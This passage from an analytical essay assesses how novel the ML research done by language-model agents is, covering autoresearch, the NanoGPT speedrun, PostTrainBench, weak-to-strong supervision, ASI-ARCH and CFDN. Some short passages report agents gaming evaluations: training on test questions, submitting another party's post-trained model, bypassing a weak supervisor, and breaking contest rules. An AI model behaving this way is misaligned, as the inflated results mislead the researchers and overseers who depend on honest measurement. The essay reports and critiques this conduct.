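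Karpathy listed the main changes in a post, which gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) paraphrases. The table shows a grade for each one, and for changes from a second round and from shorter sessions with the public version.

| Run | Change | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| First round | Multiplier added to normalized queries and keys | 3 |
| First round | Regularization added to value embeddings | 1 |
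| First round | Wider attention windows | 1 |
| First round | New averaging rates in the AdamW optimizer | 1 |
| First round | New weight-decay schedule and starting weights | 1 |
| Second round | Smear gate | 3 |
| Second round | Backout connection | 3 |
| Public version | Batch size halved | 1 |
| Public version | Model depth changed to nine layers | 1 |
| Public version | New learning rates for the input and output embeddings | 1 |
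| Public version | New base frequency in the encoding of word order | 1 |

The multiplier is the most interesting change of the first round. Nanochat scales every query and key to a standard length before comparing them, which keeps training stable but also limits how far apart the comparison scores can be. The softmax function then spreads attention too evenly. If two tokens have scores of 1 and 0, they get 73% and 27% of the attention. Doubling the scores changes that to 88% and 12%. Earlier versions of this normalization already included such a multiplier, so the agent added a known part that was missing, and a reader could just as well call the change a bug fix and rate it 1.

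A larger oversight was that Nanochat had no regularization on its value embeddings, so nothing limited their size during training. These are lookup tables that add information about each token to the values in attention, and Wang (2026), in *Nanochat*, puts them at about 55% of the model's parameters. Karpathy had missed the problem, and finding it took patience and a careful reading of the code. But regularization is one of the oldest techniques in the field, and the parts that the agent adjusted also came from people. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists value embeddings, normalized queries and keys, and a mix of short and long attention windows among the techniques that human contestants were using before July 2025.

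The 20 changes carried over to a model twice as deep, but some findings of the public version look much less reliable. In *Auto-research*, adlrocha reports that halving the batch size was the largest single gain in one session of ten and a half hours. Smaller batches leave time for more updates in a five-minute run. A month earlier, Karpathy had doubled the batch size for a 26-layer model because larger models do better with larger batches. The agent's largest gain therefore suits the conditions of its test but is a change in the wrong direction for a larger model. Another gain, from raising the learning rate gradually over the first 5% of training, did not reproduce in a later session.

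The human record just before the agent's cut the time from about 2.76 hours to 2.02, a saving of 27%, mainly by switching to a dataset that a contributor had suggested. Karpathy had tried other datasets many times without success. The agent could not have made this change in the public version of autoresearch, because the data preparation is in the file that it is not allowed to edit.

### Tuning or research?

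Critics told Karpathy that autoresearch was a rediscovery of AutoML, the older practice of searching automatically for good model designs and settings. Karpathy replied that the older methods were far weaker, because a language model can write arbitrary code, learn from earlier experiments and search the internet. A Hacker News commenter argued that ordinary statistical tuning would have found most of the changes autoresearch actually made, and found them faster, but gave no measurements.

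Both sides are partly right. A conventional tuner varies only the settings that someone lists for it, so it would not have found a missing multiplier. But most of the changes that survived were to settings anyone would list. Karpathy conceded in the same discussion that the agent defaults to something like hyperparameter tuning unless its instructions are more specific, and he had briefly considered calling the project "autotune".

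For the second round, Karpathy told the agent to draw inspiration from modded-nanogpt, the public contest that produced Muon. The time to beat GPT-2 fell again, from 1.80 to 1.65 hours. Besides more tuning, the agent added two architectural components. The smear gate mixes some of the previous token's embedding into the current one, and the backout connection subtracts part of a middle layer's output before the final prediction. Karpathy correctly pointed out that these are new code and not settings, but both were already in modded-nanogpt. The agent gets a grade 3 because it moved them from one codebase to another, while a person who invented either could claim a 4.

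*AutoResearch-RL* (2026) adds reinforcement learning to the same loop. Its agent also edits a training script under a fixed time limit, but each edit's result is used to update the agent. After about 300 overnight iterations, the agent tuned the settings as well as or better than people had by hand.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

Modded-nanogpt also allows a direct comparison with human contestants, who mostly borrowed ideas too. METR (2026) classified all 77 records set on the contest's main track between May 2024 and March 2026. Together, these records cut training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a factor of 31. Ideas imported directly from papers or software libraries account for a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas for 3.0, and ideas invented in the contest for 1.6.

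Four of the records credit an agent alongside a person. The agents merged operations into one kernel, improved another kernel's use of memory, adjusted how the chips share work, and changed the learning rate and the length of the training texts. One of them, Station, also found that a setting had no effect in compiled code, a bug people had missed for months. METR rated all four contributions as shallow or moderate, and none as invented.

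After the first 20 records, about a third of the contributions were inventions. The chance that four records drawn at random from that period include no invention is (2/3)⁴, or about 20%. METR therefore does not conclude that agents have fewer deep ideas than people.

The company Prime Intellect gave agents far more attempts on another track of the contest. The track's rules fix the model, the data and the architecture, but let contestants change the optimizer, the schedules, the starting weights and a few other settings. The winner reaches a given validation loss in the fewest training steps, no matter how long each step takes. These rules exclude a new training regime but allow a new optimizer comparable to Muon. *Autonomous Speedrunning Experiment* reports that the reference version of Muon takes 3,500 steps and that the best public record when the agents began was 3,225.

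Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 made about 10,000 training runs over the next two weeks, using some 14,000 GPU-hours. Opus reached 2,930 steps and GPT-5.5 reached 2,950. The human record had meanwhile moved to 2,990.

Nearly every named part of Opus's winning recipe came from someone else. A contributor called nilin created Contra-Muon, a variant of Muon, and had also published the damping method that Opus used. Another contributor supplied the floor on the size of updates. For some of the matrices, Opus used SOAP, an existing optimizer that does Adam's averaging in a rotated coordinate system. Opus combined these parts and retuned the learning rate, the weight decay and the schedule. This is a good grade 3 result, and Opus did beat the people whose parts it used.

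How the agents came to each idea reveals more than the final recipe does. NorMuon and MuonEq are both closely related to Muon. NorMuon normalizes the update after Muon has equalized its directions, and MuonEq normalizes it before. Someone who had just seen NorMuon work might well try MuonEq next, but GPT-5.5 took about 74 hours to get from one to the other. Opus tried MuonEq after a subagent found it among the public submissions. Opus came across Contra-Muon only because the team had to restart the agent, which then looked at recent submissions again.

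Prime Intellect also ran a version in which every idea had to pass a novelty check before the agent could test it. Neither agent improved on the baseline with any of these ideas. Of all the speedrun experiments, this one most directly tests whether agents produce new concepts. I would not treat the result as final, because most new human ideas also fail, and the agents were poor at testing ideas fairly. They sometimes tested a new optimizer without first retuning the learning rate, and GPT-5.5 stopped runs before the learning rate had come down. In the first run, the agents dropped SOAP, which later became part of both record recipes.

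People also helped more than the word "autonomous" suggests. The team intervened about 100 times, often just to check on progress, but also when an agent broke the rules or fixated on one method. In one important early intervention, the team made clear that the agents should keep improving on each new record.

In August 2026 the company repeated the experiment on a larger scale and without internet access, so that agents could no longer read other contestants' submissions. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers 153 runs with 18 models, and some runs lasted more than a week. The agents started from a tuned baseline of 3,290 steps, and the latest human entry had a claimed result of 2,600. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726, closing 82% of that gap. Claude Opus 5 came next with 2,920.

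The models mostly arrived at the same ideas, and the stronger ones did better by experimenting more carefully. They repeated tests with borderline results using several random seeds, removed parts of the training recipe that had stopped helping, and retried rejected ideas after the recipe had changed. When Fable 5 ran out of single changes that worked, it began testing pairs of changes that each hurt results alone but helped together.

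Some agents also investigated why a method works. Muon equalizes the sizes of an update's directions by applying the polynomial ax + bx³ + cx⁵ several times, which pushes each size towards 1. Moonshot's Kimi K3 calculated that the standard coefficients leave sizes between about 0.68 and 1.13. It then searched numerically for better coefficients and got almost all sizes to within 2% of 1. In a real training run, the loss was slightly worse with the new coefficients, at 3.289 against 3.287, and Kimi K3 dropped the idea. This work would count as research if a person did it, even though the change is only a new set of coefficients.

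Still, Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any of the 153 runs, and the winning ingredients all resemble published ones. This is better evidence than METR's four records. The runs also rule out the explanation that agents merely copied the latest submissions, though the agents had learned much of the older literature in training. Prime Intellect can't tell whether the contest or the models explain the lack of new methods. The contest rewards every small gain, which favours small changes, but human contestants still developed Muon in it.

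### Post-training

*PostTrainBench* (2026) tests agents on the later stages of training. An agent gets a small pre-trained model, a target benchmark and ten hours on one H100 chip, and it may choose its own data and methods. In the March 2026 results, the best agent averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the developers' own post-trained versions of the models. Stronger agents have come out since, and OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol took part in post-training another model.

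An agent could already do better than a model's developers on a narrow target. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained a Gemma model to 89% on a test of calling software functions, while Google's own version scored 67%. The comparison favors the agent, since Google had to make a model for general use. Some agents also exploited the evaluation by training on the test questions, or by submitting a downloaded model that someone else had already post-trained. The benchmark measures how well agents carry out post-training, and an agent could score high on it without inventing a new method.

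### Supervising a strong model with a weak one

Wen and colleagues (2026), at Anthropic, chose a problem with no standard solution. If AI models become more capable than the people who supervise them, training will have to work with supervision that is often wrong. Researchers study this by letting a weak model label the training data for a stronger one. The usual measure is the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovers:

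gap recovered = (strong model with weak labels − weak model) / (strong model with correct labels − weak model)

Suppose the weak model scores 60 and the strong model would score 80 if trained on correct labels. When trained on the weak model's labels instead, the strong model recovers 23% of the gap if it scores 64.6 and 97% if it scores 79.4.

Two human researchers spent a week on methods from earlier work and recovered about 23%. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which shared their findings and code, reached 97% after 800 cumulative hours, at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 an hour. The agents worked many more hours than the two people, so the comparison is not of equal effort, but the difference is still very large on a problem that researchers care about.

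The result generalized only partly. On data the agents had not used, their best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics but 47% in programming. It produced no statistically significant improvement when the team tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The agents had probably fitted their methods to the small open models and the datasets used in the original experiments.

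Some of the methods exploited the evaluation. In mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and told the strong model to pick it, which bypassed the weak supervisor. In programming, an agent could run the code against tests and read off the correct label. Wen and colleagues caught and excluded these cases.

Grade 3 seems the safest reading for the legitimate methods. The team gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as reweighting the training data or using tools that examine a model's internal workings, both of which are established approaches. Without separate directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made less progress. People also chose the problem and how to score the results. The agents contributed a fast and thorough search for solutions, but the failure on Sonnet 4 leaves the practical value of that search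 uncertain.

### Lion and DiscoRL

Automated searches without language-model agents have produced new update rules, which makes them a useful comparison. Lion is an optimizer that Chen, Liang and colleagues presented in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023), mostly at Google. For each weight w with gradient g, it keeps one running average m and does the following:

c = 0.9m + 0.1g
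w ← w − learning rate × (sign(c) + λw)
m ← 0.99m + 0.01g

The sign function keeps only the direction of c, so every weight moves by the same amount, apart from the small shrinking term λw. Lion needs less memory than Adam because it does not keep a second running average, of squared gradients, to scale each step. Lion also mixes old and new gradients in two different proportions. The current gradient makes up 10% of the mixture used for the step but only 1% of the mixture stored for later steps.

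The Google team found the rule by evolving short programs. The search started with AdamW and inserted, deleted or altered lines at random. It tested candidates on small training tasks and moved the best to larger ones. The winning program had many lines that had little effect, and people simplified it into the three lines above.

Lion cut the compute needed to pre-train some image models by up to a factor of five. On language models, it did about as well as Adam or somewhat better. Google adopted it for a system that predicts clicks on search advertisements. Developers of language models still used AdamW, and later Muon, more often. Optimizers that use only the sign of the gradient existed before 2023, as did running averages. But the double mixture is a real change to the mechanism, so Lion is on the border between 3 and 4, and I lean towards 4.

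DiscoRL, described in *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025), goes further by learning the rule itself as a neural network. In reinforcement learning, an agent adjusts its behaviour and predictions towards certain targets, commonly including the total reward it can expect from its current position. Human-designed algorithms specify these targets, but in DiscoRL a second network produces them. That network receives data from many agents playing many games, and the system adjusts it so that agents trained on its targets collect more reward.

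The designers also gave the agents some predictions with no fixed meaning, and the second network determined how to use them. Some of these came to anticipate important events, such as upcoming rewards, in ways that the standard predictions did not. The rule learned on 57 Atari games outperformed leading human-designed algorithms on those games, including MuZero, and it also did well on games that were not used in the search. This is a clear grade 4 because what the agent learns to predict is new, although it still learns from reward by gradient steps. Google DeepMind released the code and the learned rule, so others can adopt it, but the release itself does not count as adoption. Success in games is also little evidence that the rule would help train language models.

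Both searches worked within limits that people had set. Lion's designers chose the operations that a program could contain, and DiscoRL's designers decided that a rule would consist of targets for predictions. Neither search drew on the research literature. A random edit to AdamW is as likely to produce something strange as something familiar, and tests that need little compute can screen a very large number of strange candidates. Autoresearch tried 700 changes, nearly all of them sensible. A language model's knowledge makes each attempt more likely to succeed, but probably also more similar to earlier work.

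Because the blind searches are less constrained, they take a lot of compute and need a task small enough to repeat many thousands of times. They also produce a rule with no explanation of why it works. People had to work out which lines of Lion's code mattered, and they can study DiscoRL's rule only by observing how the network behaves.

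## Agents that design model architectures

Language-model agents have come closest to producing a new mechanism in architecture design, where they can change the computation a model performs, while a faster kernel or a better optimizer leaves the model's design unchanged. The best candidates for a new mechanism are all forms of linear attention.

### Neural architecture search

People automated the design of neural networks long before language models could write code. In neural architecture search, researchers list the possible parts, such as convolutions of several sizes and ways to connect them, and a program searches for the best combination. The oldest versions evolved small networks with genetic algorithms. In 2016 Zoph and Le trained a controller network by reinforcement learning to propose architectures. The results were competitive with hand-designed networks, though the search took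 an enormous amount of compute. Later methods used much less because they trained one oversized network and scored each candidate as a part of that network.

Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, point out that nearly all these methods searched a space that people had built by hand for the task. Several studies found that the choice of space mattered at least as much as the choice of search method. One group let its program assemble models from basic mathematical operations, but this took a prohibitive amount of compute. Conventional search can only combine parts that someone has listed, so most of its results are grade 3.

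A language model can write any code, so it doesn't need a list of parts to choose from. *EvoTreeNAD* (Yu, Jiu and colleagues, 2026) gave its agents neither a starting design nor a set of parts. Their best network correctly classified about 98% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and beat the earlier search methods it was compared with. *Agentic Discovery with Active Hypothesis Exploration for Visual Recognition* (Koo, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) also began without a design. Its agents went from a network with 18.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 to a small one with 94.1%.

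An agent that is free to write any architecture can still keep producing similar designs. Jeong and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 design networks for 17 tasks, and its designs improved quickly but soon stalled. The researchers then had the model divide its best design for each task into slots and write up to eight alternative modules per slot. A conventional search tried combinations of these modules, and in most cases it found a better design than the model had. On the task with the largest gain, the error fell from 45.1% to 38.7%.

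### Linear attention and the delta rule

Ordinary attention keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens, so its memory grows with the text. Linear attention keeps one matrix S of fixed size. For each token, the model writes a value v into S under a key k, and it reads the memory by multiplying S by a query. The simplest writing rule only adds:

S_t = S_(t−1) + v_t k_tᵀ

Nothing ever leaves this memory, so two values written under the same key pile up. The delta rule, which gives the architecture DeltaNet its name, writes only a correction:

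S_t = S_(t−1) + b_t (v_t − S_(t−1) k_t) k_tᵀ

Here S_(t−1) k_t is what the memory currently returns for the key, and the bracketed term is the error in that output. For each token, the model computes b_t, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the error to correct.

Suppose values are single numbers and keys are pairs of numbers, so S is also a pair. The model stores 5 under the key (1, 0), which makes S equal to (5, 0). Later in the text, the value for that key changes to 3. The adding rule gives (8, 0), so the memory returns 8, which is neither the old value nor the new one. Under the delta rule with b = 1, the error is 3 − 5 = −2, S becomes (3, 0), and the memory returns 3.

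Even with the delta rule, storing a value under one key changes what overlapping keys return. To store 1 under the key (0.6, 0.8), the model first reads 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, so the error is −0.8 and S becomes (2.52, −0.64). The new key now returns exactly 1, but the old key returns 2.52 instead of 3. A memory of fixed size can't hold everything exactly, and much of the research on linear attention concerns which errors to accept.

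*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026) describes how people have varied the rule for updating memory in linear attention. Mamba2 and gated linear attention (GLA) let the old memory fade at a rate that depends on the input. Gated DeltaNet combined fading with the delta rule, and Gated DeltaNet-2 (GDN2) gave erasing and writing separate controls. Each changed one or two parts of the update. If these inventions score a 4 for novelty, an agent's step of the same size should also score a 4.

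### ASI-ARCH

In *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe ASI-ARCH, a system of agents that starts from DeltaNet and looks for better designs. In the paper's original title, they called the result an "AlphaGo moment", after the DeepMind program that beat a Go champion in 2016, but they dropped the phrase when they revised the paper.

In each round, a language model proposes a change to a parent design and writes the code for it in one step. The parent is drawn from the ten best designs so far. The model also receives four designs from ranks 11 to 50 and three of about 150 notes that the team distilled from some 100 papers. A novelty check compares the stated motivation with the five most similar earlier ones and rejects repeats. Other agents train the network, repair crashes and analyse the result for use in later rounds. The score averages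 the improvement in training loss, the improvement on benchmarks, and a language model's rating of the design, including its novelty.

The search ran 1,773 experiments on models with 20 million weights, and 1,350 of the designs beat DeltaNet. The team retrained about 150 of these at 340 million weights. At that size, 105 beat both DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet, and these are the 105 designs the paper calls state of the art.

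The number of such designs grew almost linearly with the number of experiments, and Xu and colleagues conclude that more compute reliably yields more discoveries. But a constant success rate against a fixed bar also produces linear growth. Three quarters of all the designs cleared the first bar, and some of the 105 are similar designs with the same name. The loss and benchmark scores of the 50 best designs kept improving during the search, which is better evidence of progress.

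For the final comparison, the team trained five designs with 1.3 billion weights on 15 billion tokens. It tested them on 14 question sets, eight of which had guided the search. The table gives average accuracy for the human-made models and three of the five designs. It also gives perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of prediction error where lower is better.

| Model | Eight search tests | Six new tests | All 14 | Perplexity |
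|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 55.76 | 44.74 | 51.04 | 17.00 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 55.09 | 44.28 | 50.46 | 16.84 |
| Mamba2 | 56.47 | 44.61 | 51.38 | 16.66 |
| FusionGatedFIRNet (agents) | 57.28 | 44.99 | 52.01 | 15.77 |
| HierGateNet (agents) | 56.59 | 45.40 | 51.79 | 16.65 |
| AdaMultiPathGateNet (agents) | 55.74 | 44.93 | 51.11 | 16.26 |

FusionGatedFIRNet, the agents' best design, beats DeltaNet by 0.97 points, and Mamba2 beats DeltaNet by 0.34. Xu and colleagues conclude from these two numbers that the agents' gain is nearly three times that of the strongest human-designed competitor.

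Differences of this size are hard to tell from noise. Gated DeltaNet is a later human improvement on DeltaNet, yet it scores 0.58 points lower here. Most of that comes from a single set of yes-or-no questions, BoolQ, on which it lost 6.6 points. Another of the tests, QA4MRE, has only 120 questions. At a score of 40%, its standard error is

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 120) ≈ 0.045

or 4.5 points, which by itself adds about 0.3 points of uncertainty to an average over 14 tests. The paper gives one score per architecture and no spread between repeated training runs. On the six tests that had not guided the search, the best design leads DeltaNet by only 0.25 points, which could easily be chance.

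The perplexity results are more convincing because they average over very many predictions. All five designs beat all three human-made models on the Wikipedia text, though HierGateNet did so by only 0.01. The designs therefore probably learn a little more from the same amount of text.

However, they need more compute to do it. In the team's measurements, the five designs processed 3,426 to 4,168 tokens per second in training and used 16 to 23 gigabytes of memory, while DeltaNet processed 5,063 tokens per second and used 11 gigabytes. In the time it took to train one of them, DeltaNet could have processed 21% to 48% more text. Xu and colleagues gave every model the same amount of text, so their results don't show which would perform best with equal training time, a comparison that would matter more to a company choosing an architecture.

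All five designs add paths around the delta rule and use gates to control how much each path contributes. FusionGatedFIRNet runs short-range and long-range paths in parallel. It gives each path its own gate instead of dividing a fixed total between them, and each attention head can adjust how long its memory lasts. Gates and short convolutions are among the most common parts in this family, so grade 3 fits these designs.

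The team's own analysis supports that grade. Xu and colleagues had a language model identify the source of every component in every design. It attributed 51.7% to the human papers, 38.2% to lessons from earlier experiments and 10.1% to original ideas. Among the 105 best designs, the original share was only 6.6%. A language model's judgment of originality is a rough measure, but a separate count of components supports the same conclusion. The best designs mostly used gates and convolutions, while exotic components, such as mechanisms borrowed from physics, were more common in the other designs. Xu and colleagues consider this the right behaviour for such a specialized field. That seems sensible as engineering advice, but they are conceding that the search worked mainly by recombination.

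ASI-ARCH discards any design whose training loss falls more than 10% below the baseline, on the assumption that the design gives the model access to later tokens. That assumption will usually be correct, but the rule could also have excluded a major discovery that produced a real improvement of that size.

The evidence on whether the new parts cause the gain is indirect. An analysing agent compares each design with closely related designs that differ in a few components, which Xu and colleagues describe as an approximation to an ablation. They also turned the lessons from the 105 designs into general rules and applied them to three other architectures at 340 million weights. Average accuracy rose by 2.05 points for GLA, 0.35 for Mamba2 and 0.14 for HGRN2, another model with a fixed-size memory. GLA had been more than two points behind the other two, so the rules mostly helped a weaker architecture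 catch up.

### Context-First DeltaNet

In October 2026, Liu and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Barbara, Pennsylvania State University and LinkedIn published a search with much better controls. It used 16 copies of GPT-6 Astra. Each copy received a profile of about 2,000 words on the tools and habits of one field, such as Bayesian filtering, cache policies or streaming algorithms. Only one profile was specifically about linear attention. The agents kept private notes and shared a record of proposals, results and lessons.

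The search had a budget of 80 iterations, each of which follows one agent's proposal. After every agent has had a turn, the system picks the one with the highest value of

average reward + 0.25 × √(log N / n)

where n is the number of iterations the agent has completed and N is the total for the team, with older iterations counting for less. An agent earns a reward when its design beats the best one so far. The second term favours agents that have had few chances. Two reviewers assess each proposal without knowing who wrote it, one for mathematics and feasibility, the other for novelty and value. A separate agent writes the code. In all, 63 of the 80 iterations ended with a fully evaluated model.

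Every architecture got the same training compute, so a design that needed more compute per token trained on less text. The system also rejected any design whose training steps took more than 1.2 times as long as those of GDN2, the starting point. Under such rules, many of the ASI-ARCH designs could not have won by using more compute.

The winning design, Context-First DeltaNet (CFDN), adds a second memory to GDN2. GDN2's matrix works like a straight line forced through the origin, so an input of zero always gives an output of zero. Statisticians usually add an intercept, a constant that lets the line cross the axis anywhere. CFDN's second memory, the context vector m, acts as an intercept by adding the same amount to the output for every query. The model updates m with each new token. This idea was not new, since the human-designed architecture Parallax had already added an intercept to linear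 attention.

With two memories, the designer has to decide which one learns first from an error. For each token, CFDN adds the predictions of both memories and subtracts the sum from the correct value to get the error δ. It corrects the vector first, works out what error remains, and then corrects the matrix:

m ← m + (c/κ) δ
δ′ = (1 − c²β/κ) δ
S ← faded S + δ′ aᵀ/κ

In these formulas, c is the weight of the vector, β is the average strength of GDN2's erasing control, a is the shifted and rescaled key, and κ is a normalizing factor that starts at 1. Suppose the two memories together predict 6 and the correct value is 10, so the error is 4. If c²β/κ is one eighth, correcting the vector reduces the error by 0.5, and the matrix learns from the remaining 3.5. The vector is meant to absorb what many tokens have in common, so that the matrix can use its limited space for information tied to particular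 keys.

This order has little effect. At the start of training c² is 1/128, so the vector's prior update shrinks the matrix's correction by less than 1%. The design's limits on c, β and κ keep the reduction to at most about 16%.

Four agents developed CFDN in turn. The linear attention specialist proposed the vector, building on Parallax. A second agent let the model learn a reference point from which to measure keys, which determines what the vector represents. A third, with expertise in adaptive filtering, rescaled the corrections to compensate for that shift. The next revision corrected the matrix before the vector. It predicted text better but did worse on common-sense questions and retrieval. This trade-off led a fourth agent, with a background in predictive representations, to ask which memory should learn first and to reverse the order in iteration 68. Drawing a new hypothesis from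 a disappointing result is part of real research, and the agents in the speedrun experiments rarely did more than test the next variation.

The table compares CFDN with GDN2 at the size used in the search and at 1.3 billion weights. The synthetic retrieval tests measure whether the model can retrieve a fact hidden in a long text.

| Measure | GDN2, 150M | CFDN, 150M | GDN2, 1.3B | CFDN, 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
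| Perplexity, Wikipedia text (lower is better) | 34.93 | 33.84 | 16.05 | 15.74 |
| Perplexity, LAMBADA (lower is better) | 54.74 | 52.33 | 11.22 | 11.04 |
| Common-sense accuracy, % | 43.60 | 43.29 | 52.65 | 54.53 |
| Synthetic retrieval, % | 25.79 | 29.76 | 66.86 | 67.29 |
| Retrieval from real texts, % | not tested | not tested | 32.52 | 33.41 |

CFDN has lower perplexity than GDN2 on both texts at both sizes, which is the best evidence of a real improvement. Its gain in synthetic retrieval shrinks from 4.0 points at the smaller size to 0.4 at the larger. Across the 14 combinations of task and text length in the larger-size average, CFDN is better in six, level in two and worse in six, including the two with the longest texts. CFDN also beats GDN2 by 1.9 points on the common-sense tests, but GDN2 had fallen behind two older architectures there, and CFDN leads the better of those by only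 0.6 points. BoolQ, the set of yes-or-no questions that moved the averages in the ASI-ARCH comparison, accounts for 0.8 of the 1.9 points.

The score that guided the search is another problem. Liu and colleagues used a faster retrieval test that gives the model the first token of the answer, then checks each later token with the correct earlier ones already in place. CFDN scored 50.0% on this test and GDN2 scored 28.9%. But on the easiest task, with texts of about 4,000 tokens, CFDN passed 98% of the faster tests and gave the right answer only 1% of the time when it had to write the whole answer itself. For GDN2, the figures were 25% and 19%.

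The search ranked designs by "utility", an average of the improvements over GDN2 in text prediction, common sense and this quick retrieval test, each divided by a fixed scale. About three quarters of CFDN's utility came from the quick retrieval test, based on working backwards from the scores of the four models in the comparison. No agent appears to have cheated, but the search partly selected for something the full retrieval test doesn't measure, which may be one reason the advantage nearly disappears in the larger model.

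The choice of score affects what agents find. Liu and colleagues ran a second search guided only by text prediction, as in Karpathy's autoresearch. It found a design with a LAMBADA perplexity of 46.4, better than CFDN's 52.3, but that design did worse than CFDN on the other three measures.

Liu and colleagues also tested which features of the team mattered. The full team's best design had a utility of 1.04. Without the disciplinary profiles, the best design had a utility of 0.54, which the team reached at iteration 22 and never improved on. Teams whose agents lost their private notes between iterations reached 0.56, and teams whose agents simply took turns reached 0.76.

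These differences are large and suggest that agents with the same background run out of ideas sooner. Still, each figure is the best of about 65 designs from a single run, so it depends heavily on luck. The profiles did not obviously improve the typical proposal. Of the proposals that built on an earlier design, 9 out of 41 beat it with profiles and 12 out of 42 without them. Utility also depends on the retrieval test rather than the full test. Repeating the runs a few times and scoring them with the full test would show much more clearly whether a varied team has better ideas.

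CFDN is the best candidate for grade 4 among the architectures that language-model agents have designed. Its intercept came from Parallax, and statisticians have long fitted one part of a model first and then another part to the remaining error. But the order of CFDN's updates changes how the memory learns, which is about as large a step as GDN2's separate controls for erasing and writing. That seems just enough for grade 4. One of the reviewing agents checked for earlier work, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such safeguards don't guarantee novelty.

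The evidence that the final idea caused the improvement is weaker than the evidence that it is new. The matrix-first version differs from CFDN mainly in the order of updates, so comparing the two comes close to an ablation of that idea. But Liu and colleagues list only one random seed for training, so the difference may be due to chance. The perplexity gain persisted when model size increased more than eightfold, which is encouraging, but the larger model is still far smaller than commercial models.

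### AIRA-Compose and AIRA-Design

In *Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures*, Pepe, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied the layout of whole language models, not just linear attention. In AIRA-Compose, a system developed at Meta, 11 agents have 24 hours to arrange basic building blocks into models with a few million weights. The system then scales the best layouts up to 350 million, 1 billion and 3 billion weights. This produced 14 architectures in two families. AIRAformers use transformer parts, while AIRAhybrids mix these with layers from Mamba, an architecture with a fixed-size memory.

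At 1 billion weights, the AIRA designs consistently outperformed both Llama 3.2, Meta's human-designed model, and designs from an earlier search system called Composer. The second comparison is more informative because *Composer* (Acun, 2026) had already reported hybrids that beat Llama 3.2. The Composer system also searched at a small scale and enlarged the best results, and its designs raised average accuracy by up to about 2%. Agents were therefore not needed to beat Llama 3.2, though they did find better layouts than Composer.

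People defined the design space, the building blocks and the evaluation, according to Scripps AI Enablement's *AIRA (AIRA-Compose and AIRA-Design)*, a catalogue entry on the two systems. AIRA-Compose thus resembles neural architecture search with language models in place of the older search program, and its designs are grade 3. The results at 1 billion weights are good evidence that layouts chosen at a tiny scale can keep their advantage in larger models, but weaker evidence for any particular idea, because a layout changes many things at once.

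AIRA-Design gives the agents more freedom by having them write the attention mechanism itself and the training script, so they could in principle produce a new mechanism. At the time of the preprint, Meta had not released code or weights for either system, which made it hard for outsiders to reproduce the gains or build on the designs.

### A single agent over ten weeks

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, August 2026) is a detailed record of one agent working alone to improve an unusual vision model. The agent ran roughly 100 experiments over about ten weeks and 2,400 GPU-hours, changing one thing at a time. Most vision transformers compare positions in an image with one another, but this one could compare only channels, the features that the model computes at every position. Safdar and Saadeldin chose it because standard recipes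 would not fit and the agent would have seen few examples in training.

On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 69.7% to 96.6%. About 80% of that gain came from the first change the agent kept, which added a feedforward sublayer, a small network that processes each token separately after attention. Every standard transformer has this sublayer, so the agent's most valuable step was to restore a missing standard part.

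For the first 42 experiments the agent had no access to the literature, and only 5% of its proposals changed the model's code rather than its settings. After the team gave it search tools, 76% did. That update also authorized code changes and told the agent to base its proposals on published work, so the tools may not account for the whole increase. The proposals became more varied but not more valuable. Excluding changes to the feedforward sublayer, the average successful change was worth 0.29 points before the update and 0.19 after it.

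The agent rediscovered several known results by experiment. It found that a deeper network beats a wider one with the same number of weights. It also found that randomly skipping layers during training, a common way to prevent overfitting, hurts a model that is still underfitting. These results help in judging the agent's competence as an experimenter, but they don't count as new because they already appear in prior work. Safdar and Saadeldin leave open whether the agent reasoned its way to such findings or was repeating patterns from its training.

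The agent's most interesting result goes against a standard design choice. Transformers usually divide attention into several heads, which make separate comparisons in parallel, and more heads generally help. The agent tried this twice with channel attention, and performance fell by 1.13 and 0.36 points. The agent explained that each head then sees only part of the spatial information it needs to compare channels. However, Safdar and Saadeldin credit XCiT, a human-designed channel-attention model from 2021, with using a single head for the same reason, so by their account specialists had already departed from the convention.

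The agent also never proposed, on its own initiative, several of the promising directions listed in its instructions: distillation from a larger model, channel mixers based on linear attention, sparse channel attention and gradual training schedules. It mostly continued with whatever had worked recently. It tried some of the neglected ideas only after the team demanded bold structural changes and supplied five examples, all of which it adapted.

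Some of its findings did not carry over to a larger model. Mixup, a technique that trains on blends of two images, lowered accuracy by 0.68 points on CIFAR-10 but raised it by 0.77 points in a model nearly four times as large, on a version of the dataset with 100 classes. The effects of label smoothing and of removing random layer skipping also reversed. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, 18 proposals produced only two accepted changes and a total gain of 0.26 points. Most of that gain came from adapting Linformer, a published method that reduces the computation attention requires.

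The agent changed one thing at a time, so the effect of each change is clearer than in the other searches, though it usually ran each experiment only once. Safdar and Saadeldin conclude that the agent selected and adapted ideas from the literature rather than inventing them. Grade 3 fits the agent's better changes, and many of the others are tuning.

### Adoption and use in frontier models

Xu and colleagues released the code of ASI-ARCH and all 105 designs in 2025, so other researchers could adopt them. Liu and colleagues worked on the same problem a year later and cited ASI-ARCH as a precedent for their method, but they started from GDN2 and compared CFDN only with human-designed architectures. This is only one team's choice, but if the 105 designs had become the standard to beat, the team would have had good reason to use one.

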